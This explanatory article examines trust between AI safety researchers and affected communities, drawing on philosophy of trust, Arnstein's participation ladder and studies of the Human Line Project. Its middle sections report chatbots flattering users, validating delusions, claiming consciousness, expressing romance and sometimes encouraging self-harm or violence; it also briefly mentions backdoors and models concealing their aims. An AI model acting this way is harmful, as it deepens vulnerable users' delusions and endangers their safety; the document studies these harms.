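# Trust between AI safety researchers and affected communities: working with advocacy organisations over time

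## Who is involved and what trust means here

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems do. Some of this harm falls mainly on particular groups, such as speakers of one language or people with one illness, and researchers outside the group can find it hard to notice or judge. Inclusive AI safety is research in which those groups help decide what counts as harm and how to test for it and reduce it. Supporters of this approach often say that it depends on deep trust between machine learning researchers and the communities concerned, and that such trust takes sustained engagement, meaning a working relationship that starts before anyone has defined a project and continues after the paper or product comes out.

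### The three parties

The researchers work in universities, companies and public institutes, for example on a doctoral project at the Université de Montréal, at the company Anthropic, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A university team can usually publish what it finds but cannot change a commercial model, while a company team can change the model but its employer decides what to tell the public about it.

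An affected community is a group of people whose shared condition, identity, place or experience exposes them to a particular harm from AI systems. Māori speakers are one example, because outsiders can build language technology from their recordings and texts without giving them a say in it or a share of the benefit. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count the Māori effort to control this data among nine examples of participatory AI.

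Advocacy organisations act as intermediaries between researchers and communities. They are support groups, charities, unions, rights groups and other bodies outside the research team that speak or campaign for a community. One is the Algorithmic Justice League, which the Ghanaian-American computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against bias in AI. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, note that she founded it before reports of racial prejudice in algorithmic assessments appeared, and suggest that people underrepresented in the profession may be more aware of some of the risks.

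The Montréal project involved all three parties. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on how an image-generating model should depict public space. Workshops and interviews produced 634 concepts of a good public space, which the project reduced to six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort. The organisations helped with recruitment and adapted the study to local conditions, while residents supplied the concepts and judged the images. The research team kept control of model-building and the final analytic decisions.

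The organisations in Montréal acted as intermediaries. Communities already trusted them, and they connected those communities with researchers. Even with their help, participation fell quickly in a related study of how residents see their streets. The team contacted more than a hundred organisations in 2023. Thirty-five people expressed interest, 28 took part in interviews and focus groups, and 12 completed the rating exercise.

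### The narrow and wide senses of AI safety

Researchers use "AI safety" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. In the wide sense, it means preventing any serious harm that a system does to people, even if a faulty model denies a loan to just one applicant. Those who prefer the narrow sense worry that using the wide one spreads scarce attention over too many problems.

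Harms to particular groups mostly fall under the wide sense. Researchers can reason about a catastrophe as possible victims because it threatens nearly everyone, but a group-specific harm spares most people, usually including the researchers, and an average over all users can hide it. Amugongo and colleagues describe a generative model that produced images of baboons when a user gave it African names but not English ones. An African user noticed this fault, which no test for weapons knowledge or loss of control would have found. The two kinds of work still share some methods, such as red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model to find harmful behaviour before others encounter it.

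### Trust and trustworthiness

Trusting someone means being willing to depend on their competence and goodwill when they could harm you. A full description of trust therefore includes who trusts whom, to do what, and at what risk. For example, a charity for people with eating disorders might give a university team transcripts of its members' conversations with a chatbot so the team can find out whether the chatbot encourages them to starve themselves. The charity trusts the team with the transcripts for that purpose, but may not trust it with anything else. It risks its members' privacy and its own standing with them.

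This way of breaking trust down comes largely from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. In her account, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She argues that people have to accept this vulnerability because they cannot look after everything they value alone, and anyone close enough to help with a thing is also close enough to damage it. Trust also gives the other party some discretion, within limits. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if he means well, he has taken charge of something that nobody entrusted to him. A research team that used the charity's transcripts for a new purpose without asking would be overstepping in the same way.

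Baier separates trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily habits, but if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, not betrayed. Betrayal is possible only when one has counted on the other's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry collects objections to this goodwill test. People seem to trust strangers without assuming any goodwill towards themselves, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, proposed self-interest instead: trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep the relationship going. According to the entry, however, a person can want to keep a relationship for bad reasons and ignore any interest that the other party does not know to be at stake. Similarly, a company lab that treats a patients' group well only to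 avoid bad publicity is reliable only while others can see what it does.

Deciding when trust is a good idea requires the distinction between trust and trustworthiness that the philosopher Onora O'Neill draws in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on someone else, and trustworthiness is the other person's competence, honesty and reliability, which would make that trust well placed. O'Neill's talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* puts trustworthiness first: "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." People can wrongly give trust or wrongly withhold it. O'Neill's examples are the investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children.

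Researchers who set out to raise a community's trust have the wrong aim, because a community can trust people who will harm it. Surveys of attitudes do not help much either. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure helps someone decide whether to trust a particular doctor or journalist. An advocacy organisation has to judge the particular team that has approached it, often in a field whose methods it cannot check. O'Neill thinks that people in this position need indirect evidence, such as audits, professional codes and declared conflicts of interest, and that this evidence is no use to them if only experts can understand it.

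In a third account, *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) describe trust as a moral relationship that grows through long collaboration and that people sustain by repairing it when expectations fail. They draw on Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which a person becomes a person through relations with others, and they object to frameworks that treat trust as a property developers can engineer into a system and certify, such as the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI. They also regard mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice, so researchers should not treat it as a fault to correct. Some communities have reason to mistrust researchers because researchers have abused them in the past.

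Their proposal is an argument with two worked scenarios, one in antibiotic prescribing and one in education. Some evidence on how people talk about trust comes from the earlier survey by Amugongo and colleagues of 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries. Many stressed communal relations over individual freedoms. Nine in ten had a university degree and most had links to workshops on trust and AI, so they are not representative of Africans in general.

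The relational account and O'Neill's disagree about competence. In the African relational thinking that the survey covers, a person can trust someone without being sure of their abilities, as long as the person believes that the other will act in their interest and try to meet expectations. This seems too generous for safety research, because a kind team that stores the charity's transcripts carelessly can do as much damage as an unkind one. But the same tradition holds that the trusted party becomes vulnerable too, because the relationship sets a standard for its conduct. O'Neill's lecture has little about what researchers put at stake.

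### Trust in a system and trust in the people who study it

Much writing on "trust in AI" concerns the system itself, such as whether a patient should accept a diagnostic model's answer. Many philosophers would deny that this is trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* compares it with depending on a chair or on the weather, which can leave a person hurt but not betrayed. Amugongo and colleagues also warn that calling a machine trustworthy can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions behind it.

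Trust between researchers and communities is trust in people, and it can be strong where trust in the system is weak. A union may work closely with researchers because its members distrust the hiring software that those researchers audit. But the 2025 survey paper quotes the view that trust in people, organisations, systems and data "cannot be teased apart in practice". An advocacy organisation has reason to worry about this, since its name on a study may lead people to trust a product that has not earned it.

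### What makes trust deep

Trust can be limited to one dataset and one question. Deep trust also covers uses that nobody foresaw at the start, and it survives disagreement. Baier's *Trust* (1991), a pair of lectures, similarly describes trusting as letting the other party decide how best to advance one's welfare and being willing "to delay the accounting for a while". The person who trusts gives the other party the benefit of the doubt when the first surprise is unpleasant. Contracts, by contrast, fix particular actions in advance.

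In machine learning, data collected to test one model is often used later to test or train another in ways nobody foresaw, and no consent form can describe a model that does not exist yet. If the university team wants to try the charity's transcripts on a newly released chatbot a year later, narrow trust means the two sides negotiate again from the beginning, whereas deep trust means the charity has already left some such decisions to the team and expects a phone call before the team does anything the charity would want a say in. Disagreements are just as common. For example, the charity may consider it harmful when a chatbot refuses to discuss food at all, while the researchers score the refusal as safe. If the relationship is deep, they can argue about this without either side ending the collaboration.

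Baier warns that trust can coexist with exploitation, which may go unnoticed for a long time because it is "bland and friendly". She mentions firms that keep up a family atmosphere while underpaying their workers. Trust is also an alternative to vigilance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who monitors and constrains another person beyond a certain point no longer trusts that person. An organisation that trusts deeply has therefore given up some of the checks that would show whether its trust was justified.

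### Arnstein's ladder of participation

How much a community trusts researchers is separate from how much power it has over their work. The usual scale for power comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials use the word "participation" for almost anything. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees or try to cure them of their supposed failings. An AI company that named community advisers in a launch announcement but never showed them the model would be on the lowest rung. The next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein calls tokenism, and the top three give citizens real power.

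*Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, relates the ladder to data and AI, and Mushkani and colleagues apply it to AI governance. Most of the examples below come from these two papers, though which rung an example belongs on is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Rung | What participants can do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Receive information, with no channel back | A developer publishes a model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits |
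| Consultation | Give opinions that nobody has to act on | The PRISM project surveys 1,500 people from different cultures about AI |
| Placation | Advise, while others keep the right to decide | A city sets up a local AI council with advisory powers only |
| Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions under agreed rules | In WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations help design an algorithm that allocates donations |
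| Delegated power | Hold a majority or a veto over a particular programme | A community data trust decides who may train models on its members' data |
| Citizen control | Govern the whole and set terms for outsiders | Māori organisations set the rules for Māori language data and lead the development of tools |

Mushkani and colleagues report that AI projects usually do no more than inform or consult users. They also warn of participation-washing, in which organisers present a consultation as shared decision-making although participants could change little. Even informing people is hard, which *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) attributes to the scale of training data, the technical nature of the work and people's fear of new technology.

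Low rungs can sometimes be useful. In Denver, planners wanted to teach poor residents to avoid overpriced local shops, until the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But Arnstein found that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had come to share significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because citizens angrily demanded it. Partnership worked best where residents had an organised base, money to pay their leaders, and technicians whom they could hire and fire. Advocacy organisations can supply all three, which is much of the reason to work through them. But they can also fail to represent residents. The government's own review found that most city agencies were dealing with groups that did not truly speak for the neighbourhood.

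Power can substitute for trust. Arnstein describes how citizens too embittered to plan jointly with city hall can form a separate group and hold a veto. She acknowledged that her ladder of citizen participation treats citizens and officials as two solid blocs, which they are not, and that real life might need 150 rungs.

### Community-based participatory research

The research method closest to the upper rungs is community-based participatory research, in which community members share decisions at every stage, from choosing the problem to acting on the results. It grew out of the action research of the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, and the popular education movement that the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire inspired in Latin America. Public health researchers did most to develop it, and it is still most common in medicine, where most studies of its results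 come from. Partners define a problem, study it, interpret the findings together, act, and then repeat the cycle. The method's principles include a long-term commitment to the community, and each partnership settles its own working rules.

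## What trust supplies to safety research

Supporters of inclusive AI safety value trust mainly because it helps researchers learn. They say it gives researchers private evidence, candid testimony, sound judgement of what is harmful, and acceptance of the results. The university team that wants chatbot transcripts from an eating disorder charity is again an example. The company that runs the chatbot has copies but is unlikely to give them to outsiders, so the team depends on the charity's members. Those members would gain little from sharing their transcripts, and some will agree only if they believe that the team will protect the files and keep its promises about how they are used.

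The files leave out most of what happened away from the screen. A member may have stopped eating with her family or lied to her doctor, and she is more likely to admit this to someone she does not expect to blame her. The researchers also have to decide which of the chatbot's replies were harmful. An outsider might read praise for "discipline" as ordinary encouragement, while a member with anorexia would recognise it as praise for not eating. Members who trust the team will probably correct such a misreading, but others may keep quiet or leave.

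The charity then has to believe the findings before it will warn anyone about the chatbot. Trust makes that more likely, but the charity's belief doesn't make the research more accurate. A charity can accept false results or reject true ones depending on whether it likes the researchers.

### Queer in AI and the Columbia Convening

Queer in AI, an organisation that supports queer people in the field, made an early argument linking trust to community involvement. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) argue that AI lost trust because researchers, companies and governments excluded marginalised groups from developing and overseeing technology, then built systems that served those groups badly or harmed them. In 2015 Google's image software labelled Black people as "gorillas". In 2018 Amazon's face recognition tool matched several members of the Congressional Black Caucus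 with criminals, and in 2021 Facebook's software labelled videos of Black men as "primates". Ashwin and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust the industry to regulate itself.

They insist on two remedies. Independent organisations should continually monitor and test AI systems, using published documentation and money that does not come from the companies under scrutiny. Communities should take part at every stage of development, with the power to change or stop harmful work. Researchers should build rapport with people before probing their experiences, and should explain how a system might use their data before seeking consent.

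Outsiders can misjudge what will harm a community. A developer might record every user's gender by default and see no danger in it, but trans people face an unusual amount of violence and online threats, and such a record could expose them. Ashwin and colleagues recommend leaving gender out unless users have agreed to its use for a specific purpose.

Four years later, François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, reported on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. They give four reasons for collective input into safety work:

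- It brings out knowledge that developers lack, including unusual cases and failures in real use.
- It offsets conflicts of interest, since a company's incentives often work against safety.
- People whom AI systems affect should have a say in them, and having one fosters legitimacy and trust.
- It strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge does not collect in a few large companies.

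Both documents are position statements, and neither compares projects that had a community's trust with projects that lacked it. They also treat trust largely as a result of participation and outside checks, whereas the usual claim is that trust has to come first. Both views can be true if a little trust persuades people to take part and good treatment then gives them reason to trust more, but then deep trust cannot be a requirement at the start.

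### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who have suffered psychological harm from chatbots, and for their families and friends. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, was a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec when a relative became convinced in March 2025 that he had built a conscious, loving AI with ChatGPT. Police took the man to a psychiatric hospital, where he spent three weeks. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them described hospitalisations or deaths. By November the group had documented more than 240 cases.

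Many of these people were ashamed of what had happened. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) follows Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities, and had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT said none of it was real. Another member of the support group, who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from its makers, gave the reporter only his middle name because he feared repercussions at work. Futurism found that members of the group's early chat valued the sense of safety it gave them.

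Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had spoken to who knew exactly what he was talking about, and Brooks later became the group's first employee. Brisson had credibility with members because a relative of his had been through a similar episode. Researchers could not easily have offered the same credibility, and a university ethics form could not have given it to them.

The group puts people in touch with counsellors, journalists, academics and lawyers, and its own aim is to force AI companies to change their products. Brisson expects the change to begin in the courts, and he expects governments to make it compulsory later. Brooks was among the people he referred to the lawyers who brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2025.

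Two research teams have published studies of material from the group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses complete conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses people's written accounts of what happened to them or to someone close to them.

| | Conversations (Moore and colleagues, led from Stanford) | Written accounts (Morrin and colleagues, King's College London) |
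|---|---|---|
| Who collected the material | The group passed on logs with people's consent; other participants uploaded theirs to a university survey | The group, through a form on its website, from August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Who removed identifiers | The group arranged this for the logs it passed on, before researchers saw them | The group, before the transfer |
| Terms | University ethics approval; the team does not release the full logs | University ethics approval and a data-sharing agreement; use only in this non-commercial academic study; no fee to the group |
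| What researchers went without | Demographics for people who came through the group; medical outcomes and official diagnoses | Contact details, and any means of verifying a diagnosis |

### What the conversations showed

The Stanford team received usable logs from 19 people. Brisson said his group had referred 12 of them, according to *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026). The team also advertised its survey publicly and on a private social media site, and journalists who had investigated some of the cases referred people. Every question was optional, and only four of the 19 gave any demographic information.

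The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples and drew up 53 codes, later cut to 28, to label kinds of message, such as one in which the chatbot claims to be conscious. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a Google language model scored them, and the researchers checked 560 of its decisions. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 77.9% of cases. For sensitive messages, two researchers checked everything the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged as expressing violent ones.

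More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user excessively. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. This correlation may partly reflect users who were already deeply attached.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases where users had violent thoughts. Moore and colleagues mostly report that the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but give the figure as 17% in one passage.

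In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Moore told Dupré that his earlier research on chatbots and mental health had used simulated users. He wanted to see what happened with real ones. The researchers needed private chat logs to measure how often a behaviour occurred and what followed, because a public post about a delusion may quote a striking exchange but rarely includes the thousands of messages around it. The sample is still too small and self-selected to show how common such episodes are.

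The study offers less evidence that trust improves judgement of what is harmful. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, wrote the codes, drawing on the logs and on clinical questionnaires about psychosis. Participants supplied the conversations and, by coming forward, showed that they thought something had gone wrong. Inclusive AI safety would also let them help decide which messages counted as harmful.

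A larger role would not have settled every question, because people in the group disagree. One moderator told Michigan Public that the hardest encounters involve a member who has recently come out of a delusion and still speaks of the chatbot with reverence. This can upset relatives who feel they have lost someone to it. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic interest in users. Relatives may well agree, but some former users might miss the friendship, and a team that trusted only one side would not learn what the other thinks.

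### What the written accounts added

Morrin and colleagues screened 237 responses to the group's form and removed duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail. That left 185 accounts, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinical raters read each account and found delusions clearly present in 102. In 50 of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Isolation appeared in 56.8% of all accounts and job loss in 16.8%, and four accounts described a death by suicide.

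Some of the most useful testimony came from people other than the user. Accounts from relatives and others mentioned isolation 53.9 percentage points more often than first-hand accounts did, and loss of insight 37.9 points more often. Someone experiencing a delusion may not recognise it, and so may never respond to a call for people harmed by chatbots. A support group that also helps families can learn of such cases through relatives. But Morrin and colleagues note that the cases relatives reported may also have been more severe or conspicuous.

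The group's influence on the evidence went beyond recruitment. It had designed the form before the study, and the version for relatives included questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they thought the AI was conscious, alive or real. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 46.1% of the accounts with clear delusions. The belief may be that common, since it also appears throughout the Stanford logs, but people tend to mention something more often when asked about it directly than when asked an open question.

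Brisson is a co-author of the paper and the group's chief executive. The King's College researchers coded and analysed the data independently, which limits his possible influence on the results. They could not correct for the fact that people had chosen to report harm to an organisation that campaigns against it. They therefore call their findings preliminary signals and make no claims about how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The two studies also do not fully corroborate each other, because both drew on people who had found the same group.

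### A benchmark from the same logs

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turns the Stanford logs into a safety test. It uses 589 conversation excerpts from 18 participants, all from the same 391,562 messages. A newer model is given the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked to reply. Another model then judges the reply for 16 of the behaviours coded in the earlier study. Previous tests of this kind had relied on simulated conversations.

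Newer models generally did better, though unevenly. In the selected passages, 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behaviour such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a since-replaced OpenAI model. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 improved on the original by only 16 percentage points. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of those passages, its rate of delusional behaviour also fell, to 50.3%.

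Long conversations made several behaviours worse. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of a passage, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They could not reliably remove identifying details from such long extracts, so they do not release them. Other scientists therefore cannot check the evidence that depends most on participants' willingness to share. The paper is inconsistent about the shorter passages. In one place the researchers offer reviewed excerpts under a data use agreement, and in another they write that they release code but no evaluation data.

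The group readily accepted the first Stanford study. Brisson told Dupré that its findings were consistent with the 350 cases his organisation had received. Results that confirm existing beliefs are easy to accept, and neither study has yet tested the relationship with a less welcome finding, such as that chatbots played little part in most members' breakdowns. OpenAI did not respond to Patriquin's request for comment before publication. It had given the Stanford researchers computing credits and a gift, a kind of funding that Ashwin and colleagues regard as a conflict of interest. William Agnew is an author of both papers.

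### Whether trust is a precondition

People who call trust a precondition may mean that inclusive AI safety is impossible without deep trust between researchers and an affected community, or they may make the weaker claim that trust widens what researchers can learn. The Human Line Project is mostly evidence for the weaker claim, although it looks like good evidence for the stronger one.

Seven of the 19 participants in the Stanford study reached the researchers without the group's referral. SPIRALS, the Stanford-based team behind the study, still has an open invitation on its website for anyone who has had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and sharing transcripts is optional. People who respond need only limited trust in the university. Nobody can say how many of the other 12 would have answered a public call.

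The group and the researchers also had at most about five months to get acquainted before collection began, since Brisson founded the group at the end of March 2025 and the Stanford survey opened in September. The deepest trust was probably between members and the group. The group's data-sharing agreement with King's College spelled out what the researchers could do, and the group kept names and contact details to itself. The case suggests that when members trust an intermediary deeply, the intermediary and researchers can work together with only narrow trust between them.

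Much research on harm to particular groups needs no partnership. The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, needed only to run Amazon's tool on photographs of members of Congress to find that it matched members of the Congressional Black Caucus with criminals. Researchers can also analyse what people write about chatbots on public forums, although they should consider whether the writers would object.

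A defender of the strong claim can correctly answer that such work may be good safety research without being inclusive, because the affected people did not help decide what counted as harm. But this supports the claim only if people cannot share decisions with researchers they distrust, and they can if they have enough power. Arnstein's embittered citizens distrusted city hall and still held a veto over its plans. A patients' group with a contractual right to reject a definition of harm could likewise work with a company it dislikes, though the work would be slower and the members might say less.

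The strong claim is therefore false as a general rule. The weak claim is well supported for private evidence and candid testimony, but the Human Line studies leave it largely untested for judgement of harm because the researchers wrote the codes themselves.

### Accountability instead of trust

Some critics would put enforceable rights and outside verification ahead of trust, partly because trust can be misplaced and people in distress are poorly placed to check. The Social Science Research Council warns of experiments without participants' meaningful consent. It also says that telling people about the use of AI can reduce their trust, while concealing it risks greater harm if they find out later. An organisation that cared only about keeping trust high would therefore have a reason to conceal its use of AI, which a legal duty to disclose would prohibit.

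The benefits of trust are also uneven, because they depend on someone having started a group and on other people learning about it. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 127 came from North America and one from Africa, and the Stanford team excluded logs in languages other than English. A right to complain, or a duty on companies to report harm, would protect people who have never heard of the Human Line Project.

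The companies also have far more evidence than any support group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Reporters at Michigan Public could not verify the estimate. Moore and colleagues had evidence from 19 people. They ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers also want lawmakers to require more openness about how companies tune their models for safety, and clear rules for what happens when a user seems likely to hurt someone. Brisson relies on courts and legislation, rather than trust, to make the companies change.

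Supporters of trust can reply that people must be willing to use their legal rights. The lawsuits against OpenAI came partly through the group. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who helped to bring them, told Patriquin that she had been checking who was legitimate when Brisson first wrote to her. She met him, found him sincere and willing to share his material, and took some time to work out how they might collaborate. Some trust followed from this checking, and without that relationship the lawyers would have had to find Brooks and the others another way.

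Compulsory reporting also has limits. A company can report only the harms somebody has told it to look for, and automated searches miss some of those, for example when users write about suicide in euphemisms. The privacy problem in *DelusionEval* would also grow. If eight researchers could not reliably anonymise long conversations from 18 people who had agreed to share them, a company would struggle to do so for hundreds of thousands of people who had not agreed. Asking for consent would help, and people are more likely to give it to someone they trust.

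The accountability argument is strongest where a company has power over people who cannot easily leave or inspect its product. Those people can gain much more from audits and penalties than from trusting the company first. The argument is weaker between independent researchers and the people they want to learn from, because no law can make a frightened person describe honestly what happened to her. Ashwin and colleagues ask for both outside verification and participation, which seems right, though a community that can get only one from a company should usually choose verification.

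### The objection from severe risks

Researchers who work on catastrophic risks can object that much of their subject has nothing to do with any particular community. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon requires biologists, a secure place to run the tests, and some secrecy, since public discussion of the details might help an attacker. Testing whether a model conceals its aims from its developers requires access to its internal workings. No support group or union has special knowledge of such dangers. Partnerships take months or years to build, and this would take time away from work on dangers that could kill a great many people.

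The report on the Columbia Convening partly supports this. François and colleagues favour participation, but they set aside advanced attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or planting a backdoor in the model, because these need technical measures that merit a separate discussion. The gaps in participation they list concern other things, such as tests in more languages and better reporting of incidents.

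They also provide grounds for a reply. In their view, nobody can show that an AI system is safe without specifying what it is for, because people will accept different levels of harm in a school and in a hospital. The people in the school or hospital have a claim to help set that level. This argument is persuasive for systems in a known setting, but less so for a model that can design a pathogen, because such a model would be dangerous in almost any setting.

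Some severe harms fall on particular communities. François and colleagues write that military targeting systems contributed to a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. The people at risk were not users of the software, so a test that considered only users would have missed them.

Knowledge from one community can also help research on other risks. The Stanford logs came from people who had suffered an unusual and personal kind of harm, but they showed that a model can behave worse after hundreds of messages than after twenty. Anyone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour only in short exchanges could miss a similar decline. Researchers did not strictly need the community's help to find this, since they might have discovered it with simulated conversations, and some had already begun to study the effect of long conversations. The severe-risk objection therefore holds for a good deal of technical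 work, but it does not apply to harms that only some people experience.

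## Where distrust of researchers comes from

A community may distrust AI safety researchers because of what other researchers did to it, because AI systems already in use have harmed its members, or because of who works in AI safety and what they choose to study. Most individual researchers had no part in the first two, but when one first emails an advocacy organisation, it has little to judge them by except how other researchers have behaved.

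### Tuskegee and the Havasupai samples

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, of whom 399 had syphilis. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" but withheld effective treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended only after a whistleblower took it to the press. Intermediaries can help bring people into useful studies, but trust in them can also keep people in a harmful one. The Tuskegee study lasted so long partly because the men trusted Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse who drove them to appointments and stayed with the project throughout.

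The Havasupai case is closer to what could go wrong in AI research. In 1989 members of the tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was spreading among them. Researchers collected blood from about 400 people, though *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* gives lower numbers. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, the consent form covered "behavioral/medical disorders", but the people who signed it believed they were helping only with diabetes research. The team found no genetic link to diabetes and used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration.

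Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003, when she attended a dissertation presentation at the university. The tribe sued in 2004. It won money and the return of the samples in a 2010 settlement, as *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* recounts. Some of the harm was unrelated to health or privacy. The law professor Hank Greely explains in the interview *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the Havasupai know their ancestors were created in the canyon, and that researchers had used their DNA to support an origin in Asia.

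The researchers had a signed form and a university board's approval for work on schizophrenia, so they could say they had followed the rules. A machine learning team with a broadly worded form would be in a similar position. Making amends would be harder for that team, because one community's transcripts are difficult to remove from a model already trained on them, whereas a university can return blood. Communities also have the more everyday complaint that researchers leave once they have a paper.

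### The tenofovir trials

Distrust can also stop research before it produces results. In 2004 researchers wanted to know whether taking tenofovir, an HIV drug, every day would protect uninfected people from the virus. American institutions, including the National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, paid for trials among people at high risk in several poorer countries. According to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*, the Cambodian trial was meant to recruit 960 sex workers, and the one in Cameroon had enrolled 400 people when it stopped.

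The Women's Network for Unity, a union of Cambodian sex workers, asked for insurance to cover injuries from the trial, and the researchers refused. In Cameroon, the research ethics group REDS wanted participants to have female condoms and a consent process they could understand. Activists also complained that the Cameroonian trial had five counsellors for 400 people. Groups at every site asked for guaranteed treatment for anyone who caught HIV during the study. The demand was hard to dismiss because the researchers could only learn whether the drug worked by counting infections among participants.

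In July 2004, protesters took over the stand of the drug's maker, Gilead, at an international AIDS conference in Bangkok. Cambodia's prime minister then stopped the trial in his country before anyone enrolled. Cameroon's health minister halted the trial there in February 2005, after activists made their case on French television.

Singh and Mills (2005), in *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, blame the activists for much of this. Rumours had spread that researchers were injecting participants with HIV. An official inquiry in Cameroon found the rumours false and recommended that the trial be allowed to resume once its sponsors had corrected some administrative faults. The trial investigators said they had involved activist groups in designing the trials. Singh and Mills nonetheless think that a genuine attempt to address the groups' concerns might have prevented the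 closures.

Folayan and Peterson (2020), in *HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines*, put much more of the blame on the researchers. They conducted 62 interviews between 2005 and 2011 with activists, participants, scientists and officials. In their account, local groups first sent letters and emails and asked for meetings. They turned to allies abroad, such as Act Up–Paris, after researchers ignored them or refused to change anything. Researchers then told journalists and medical journals that foreign activists were behind the protests, implying that sex workers and African scientists could not have read a trial protocol for themselves.

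Folayan belongs to a Nigerian organisation that took part in the dispute, so this account is not neutral. But later guidelines from UNAIDS, the World Health Organization and the advocacy group AVAC support it, since they adopted several of the local groups' requests.

| What local groups asked for | What the trials offered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean needles for people who inject drugs (Thailand) | Condoms; the US sponsor also promised bleach and methadone | Guidelines call for clean needles and syringes |
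| Female condoms for sex workers (Cameroon, Nigeria) | Male condoms | Female condoms became part of the standard package |
| Guaranteed treatment for people who became infected (all sites) | Referral in one account, antiretroviral drugs in the other | Guidelines tell researchers to arrange access before a trial starts |
| An end to the drug after any severe illness, even an unrelated one (Nigeria) | A restart once a severe but unrelated illness had eased | Unresolved |
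| A safety trial in a less vulnerable group first | No such trial | Unresolved |

The unresolved requests would have changed the trial's design. The guidelines encourage researchers to consult communities, but do not include designing trials with them as part of consultation. Folayan and Peterson add that researchers can now count their meetings with a community and present the total as evidence of engagement.

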